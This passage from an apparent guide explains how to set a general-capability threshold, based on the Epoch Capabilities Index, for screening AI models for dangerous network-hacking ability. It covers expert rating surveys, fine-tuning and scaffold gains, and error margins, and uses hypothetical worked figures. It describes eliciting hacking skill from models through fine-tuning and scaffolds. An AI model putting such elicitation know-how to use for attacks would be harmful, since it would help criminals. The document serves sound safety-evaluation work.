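The alternative is to ask experts directly, as the OECD did. Its 12 computer scientists gave their confidence, from 0% to 100%, that AI could carry out each of 13 tasks from six occupations, such as nursing and metalwork. Each expert's average across the tasks was between 30% and 73%, and ten of the twelve averages were between 40% and 60%. On four tasks, at least seven experts agreed that AI could do the task, and on five others at least seven agreed that it couldn't. If the experts had chosen randomly among the five possible answers, about four tasks would have had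 a majority for yes or no, so nine suggests real but modest agreement.

Some of the disagreement was about what kind of system to imagine. Kalamova reports that the experts often raised the difference between a general-purpose system and one built for the task, and made their own assumptions. An evaluator should therefore tell the raters how much specialised investment to assume. The wording of a task may also matter. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings, perhaps because the missing details made them look easier. In a second survey, the OECD asked for separate ratings of the capabilities behind each task. The experts found the categories vague and the scale confusing, and the results only partly matched those of the first survey.

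The OECD has since developed nine scales with five levels each. Its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* proposes rating the level a job requires on each scale and calculating the gap to current AI. It tentatively rates adapting lessons to pupils' needs at level 5 in both language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. *The OECD AI exposure measure* turns such gaps into an index for occupations. However, the OECD considers the scales too broad for evaluating specific applications. According to its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the scales also describe the state of the art across all kinds of AI, as of November 2024 in the first version. A job with no gap on any scale might therefore still need several different systems.

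One rater is too few, whichever scales the evaluator chooses. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, has eight analysts rate each item. O\*NET's *Appendix 1. Item Rating Level Statistics* gives the standard error as the standard deviation of their ratings divided by the square root of eight. If eight ratings have a standard deviation of one level, the standard error is 0.35, and the average is uncertain by about 0.7 levels either way. The standard error measures how much the raters disagree, but not whether they all made the same mistake.

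### 4. Plot success on the task against a general score

The evaluator now runs many existing models on the two remaining stages, in sequence, and compares their success with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Suppose about eight models are near each of these levels:

| ECI | Average success | Best model's success |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 12% | 25% |
| 150 | 24% | 39% |
| 155 | 38% | 52% |
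| 160 | 51% | 66% |

Models reach the dangerous level of 50% at an ECI of 160 on average, but the best model reaches it at 155. The lower figure is the better threshold, because a threshold should show what is possible at a given level of general capability, and the average includes models whose developers weren't interested in hacking. Dul's necessary condition analysis draws its line along the upper edge of the data for the same reason.

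Some evidence suggests that this upper edge is also more regular than the raw scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models by the computing power used in their initial training. Before further training, larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. After further training, the best scores rose much more consistently with computing power. This supports the assumption that more general capability doesn't lower the best achievable score, though computing power is only a rough stand-in for general capability.

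The threshold depends heavily on the success rate chosen in the first step. If the evaluator had required success in only a quarter of attempts, the threshold would have been 145.

The choice of general score matters too. Epoch AI says the ECI combines 41 benchmarks. The evaluator should leave out any that test hacking, or hacking results will partly be used to predict hacking performance. When Epoch launched the index in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks. The ADeLe Team, which would like evaluators to use its own method, objects that one number explains less than 18 do and that the ECI scale can shift whenever Epoch adds models or benchmarks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the score into four, including one for agentic capabilities that might predict hacking better than the total.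 But four of its ten runs settled on a slightly different solution from the rest, so the extra detail makes the scores less stable.

### 5. Add specialised investment to weaker models

The figure of 155 applies to models as their developers released them. To find out how much fine-tuning lowers the threshold, the evaluator takes models that fell short, fine-tunes them on hacking and tests them again. Suppose the weakest model to reach 50% after fine-tuning has an ECI of 149, and the weakest to reach it with a good scaffold alone has an ECI of 151. Fine-tuning then lowers the threshold by 6 points and the scaffold lowers it by 4. The evaluator uses each model's ECI from before these changes, because a developer screens a model before users modify it.

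The budget for this step should be larger than the criminal's $5,000, because someone with far more money might fine-tune a model and publish it, and the criminal could then download it for free. OpenAI likewise assumed a budget of millions of dollars in its worst-case test.

Most evaluators will probably stop too early. An evaluator can check for this by recording how far the threshold has fallen at each level of spending. If the first $10,000 lowers it by 4 points and the next $90,000 by only 2, further spending may not lower it much more. If the next $90,000 lowers it by another 4, the threshold is still falling, and the last one measured is only an upper limit. The evaluator should also read the records of failed attempts. A model that fails because it refuses or uses a tool wrongly is much closer to success than one that never finds an approach to try.

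### 6. Set the line below the result and decide what reopens it

The evaluator subtracts both gains, then another 5 points for measurement error:

155 − 6 − 4 − 5 = 140.

The ECI has measurement error both for the models that set the threshold and for the new model that the developer wants to screen. If each is uncertain by 3.5 points and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points.

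The error in an ECI estimate depends on the benchmarks used. In a toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The noise in the benchmark score is about 4 percentage points in both cases, but the curve is so flat near the top that this noise corresponds to a much wider range of ECI values. The exact curves are not meant to be taken seriously, but they show why an evaluator can estimate a model's ECI more precisely from benchmarks on which it scores somewhere in the middle.

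An ECI threshold of 140 would fall between two of OpenAI's smaller models from August 2025. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists a version of GPT-5 nano at 138.8 and one of GPT-5 mini at 142.0, so only GPT-5 mini would need thorough tests under this screen. They are only about three points apart, but on the same set of FrontierMath problems GPT-5 nano scored 8% and GPT-5 mini scored 19%.

If the leading models' scores rise by 15 points a year, which is close to Epoch's estimates, they will reach 140 a year before they reach 155. The developer therefore has to begin thorough testing a year earlier than it would if it relied on the results for unmodified models. Because of this margin, many of the models it tests in that year will turn out to be harmless.

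The 5-point margin covers only measurement error. If somebody publishes a scaffold next year that adds 3 points more than the present one does, it will use up more than half of that margin. The evaluator should therefore revisit the estimate when someone releases a new scaffold, dataset or fine-tuned model for hacking, when a model below the line does unexpectedly well at hacking, or when Epoch changes how it calculates the index. The evaluator should also revisit it if they had assumed that users couldn't retrain a model and its parameters are then published. Since many improvements attract little notice, the estimate should also expire after a fixed time, such as the six months in METR's template.

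### Where the estimate can fail

The subtraction assumes that the gains from fine-tuning and the scaffold can be added together. If they overlap, for instance because both mainly get the model to check its work, the two together might add only 7 points. The line would then be lower than necessary, which wastes effort but is safe. The gains may also reinforce each other. A scaffold is useless to a model that can't follow its instructions, as Provos found with a small version of Qwen, and fine-tuning might teach the model to follow them. If the two together added 15 points, the threshold would be 140, and the line would have no margin left.

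Lewis's objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies here too, because 6 points near the top of the ECI may not equal 6 points lower down. The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by testing models with both fine-tuning and the scaffold. If a model at 145 reaches 50%, the sum was about right. If a model at 141 also does, the line is too high. This test relies only on the ECI ranking the models correctly, although the margin for error is still in points.

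It is harder to know whether anyone has built the best specialist. An attempt to make a weak model dangerous may fail only because the evaluator had too little data or the wrong approach. An evaluator who had tested only language models at chess would have concluded that grandmaster play takes an enormous amount of general capability. The estimate is least reliable for tasks that suit specialist systems as well as chess does, and exploit writing comes fairly close. For such tasks, training a small model from scratch might work better than fine-tuning another general one.

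Finally, there may be few models near the line. Epoch AI prioritises testing the leading models, so its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". The best of a few models usually scores lower than the best of many. Suppose that success rates at an ECI of 155 follow a bell curve with a mean of 38% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of three models would then score about 46% on average, and the best of thirty about 58%. In the table, that difference would move the threshold by about four ECI points. The evaluator can reduce the problem by testing more models, including versions fine-tuned by hobbyists, or by fitting a curve to a high percentile of the scores instead of using only the best score.

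### What a low or high general score can support

An ECI of 125, well below the line, is good evidence that a new model can't do the criminal's work, provided nobody has specially trained it to. The line came from general models plus the fine-tuning and scaffolds that the evaluator tried, so it doesn't cover a model whose developer spent most of the training on exploits. Such a model could easily have a low ECI, as DeepSeek Coder 33B did. To rule out the capability, an evaluator therefore needs evidence about the model's training as well as its score.

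The developer can supply this evidence from its own records. An outsider who has downloaded the model usually can't, and not knowing of any special training is weaker evidence than a list of what the training contained. The outsider can instead test the model on exploit writing, making a real effort to elicit the skill. A poor result together with a low ECI makes hidden special training much less likely. But if the evaluator can't learn about the training and has no good test of the skill, the low ECI shows only that the model is not a strong generalist.

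A high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, either. The threshold is the score at which the best model succeeds. In the table, the average model at an ECI of 155 controlled the network in only 38% of attempts, and even at 160, roughly half of the models would succeed in fewer than 50% of attempts. A developer may also have filtered out the relevant knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

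A high score on one test of a broad ability is also not enough because, according to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on an easy test of reasoning and below 15% on a demanding one. A developer whose model has an ECI score of 160 should run the network test on it, using the best fine-tuning and scaffold the developer can build. If the model still falls well short, that result is better evidence about its hacking ability than the ECI score is.
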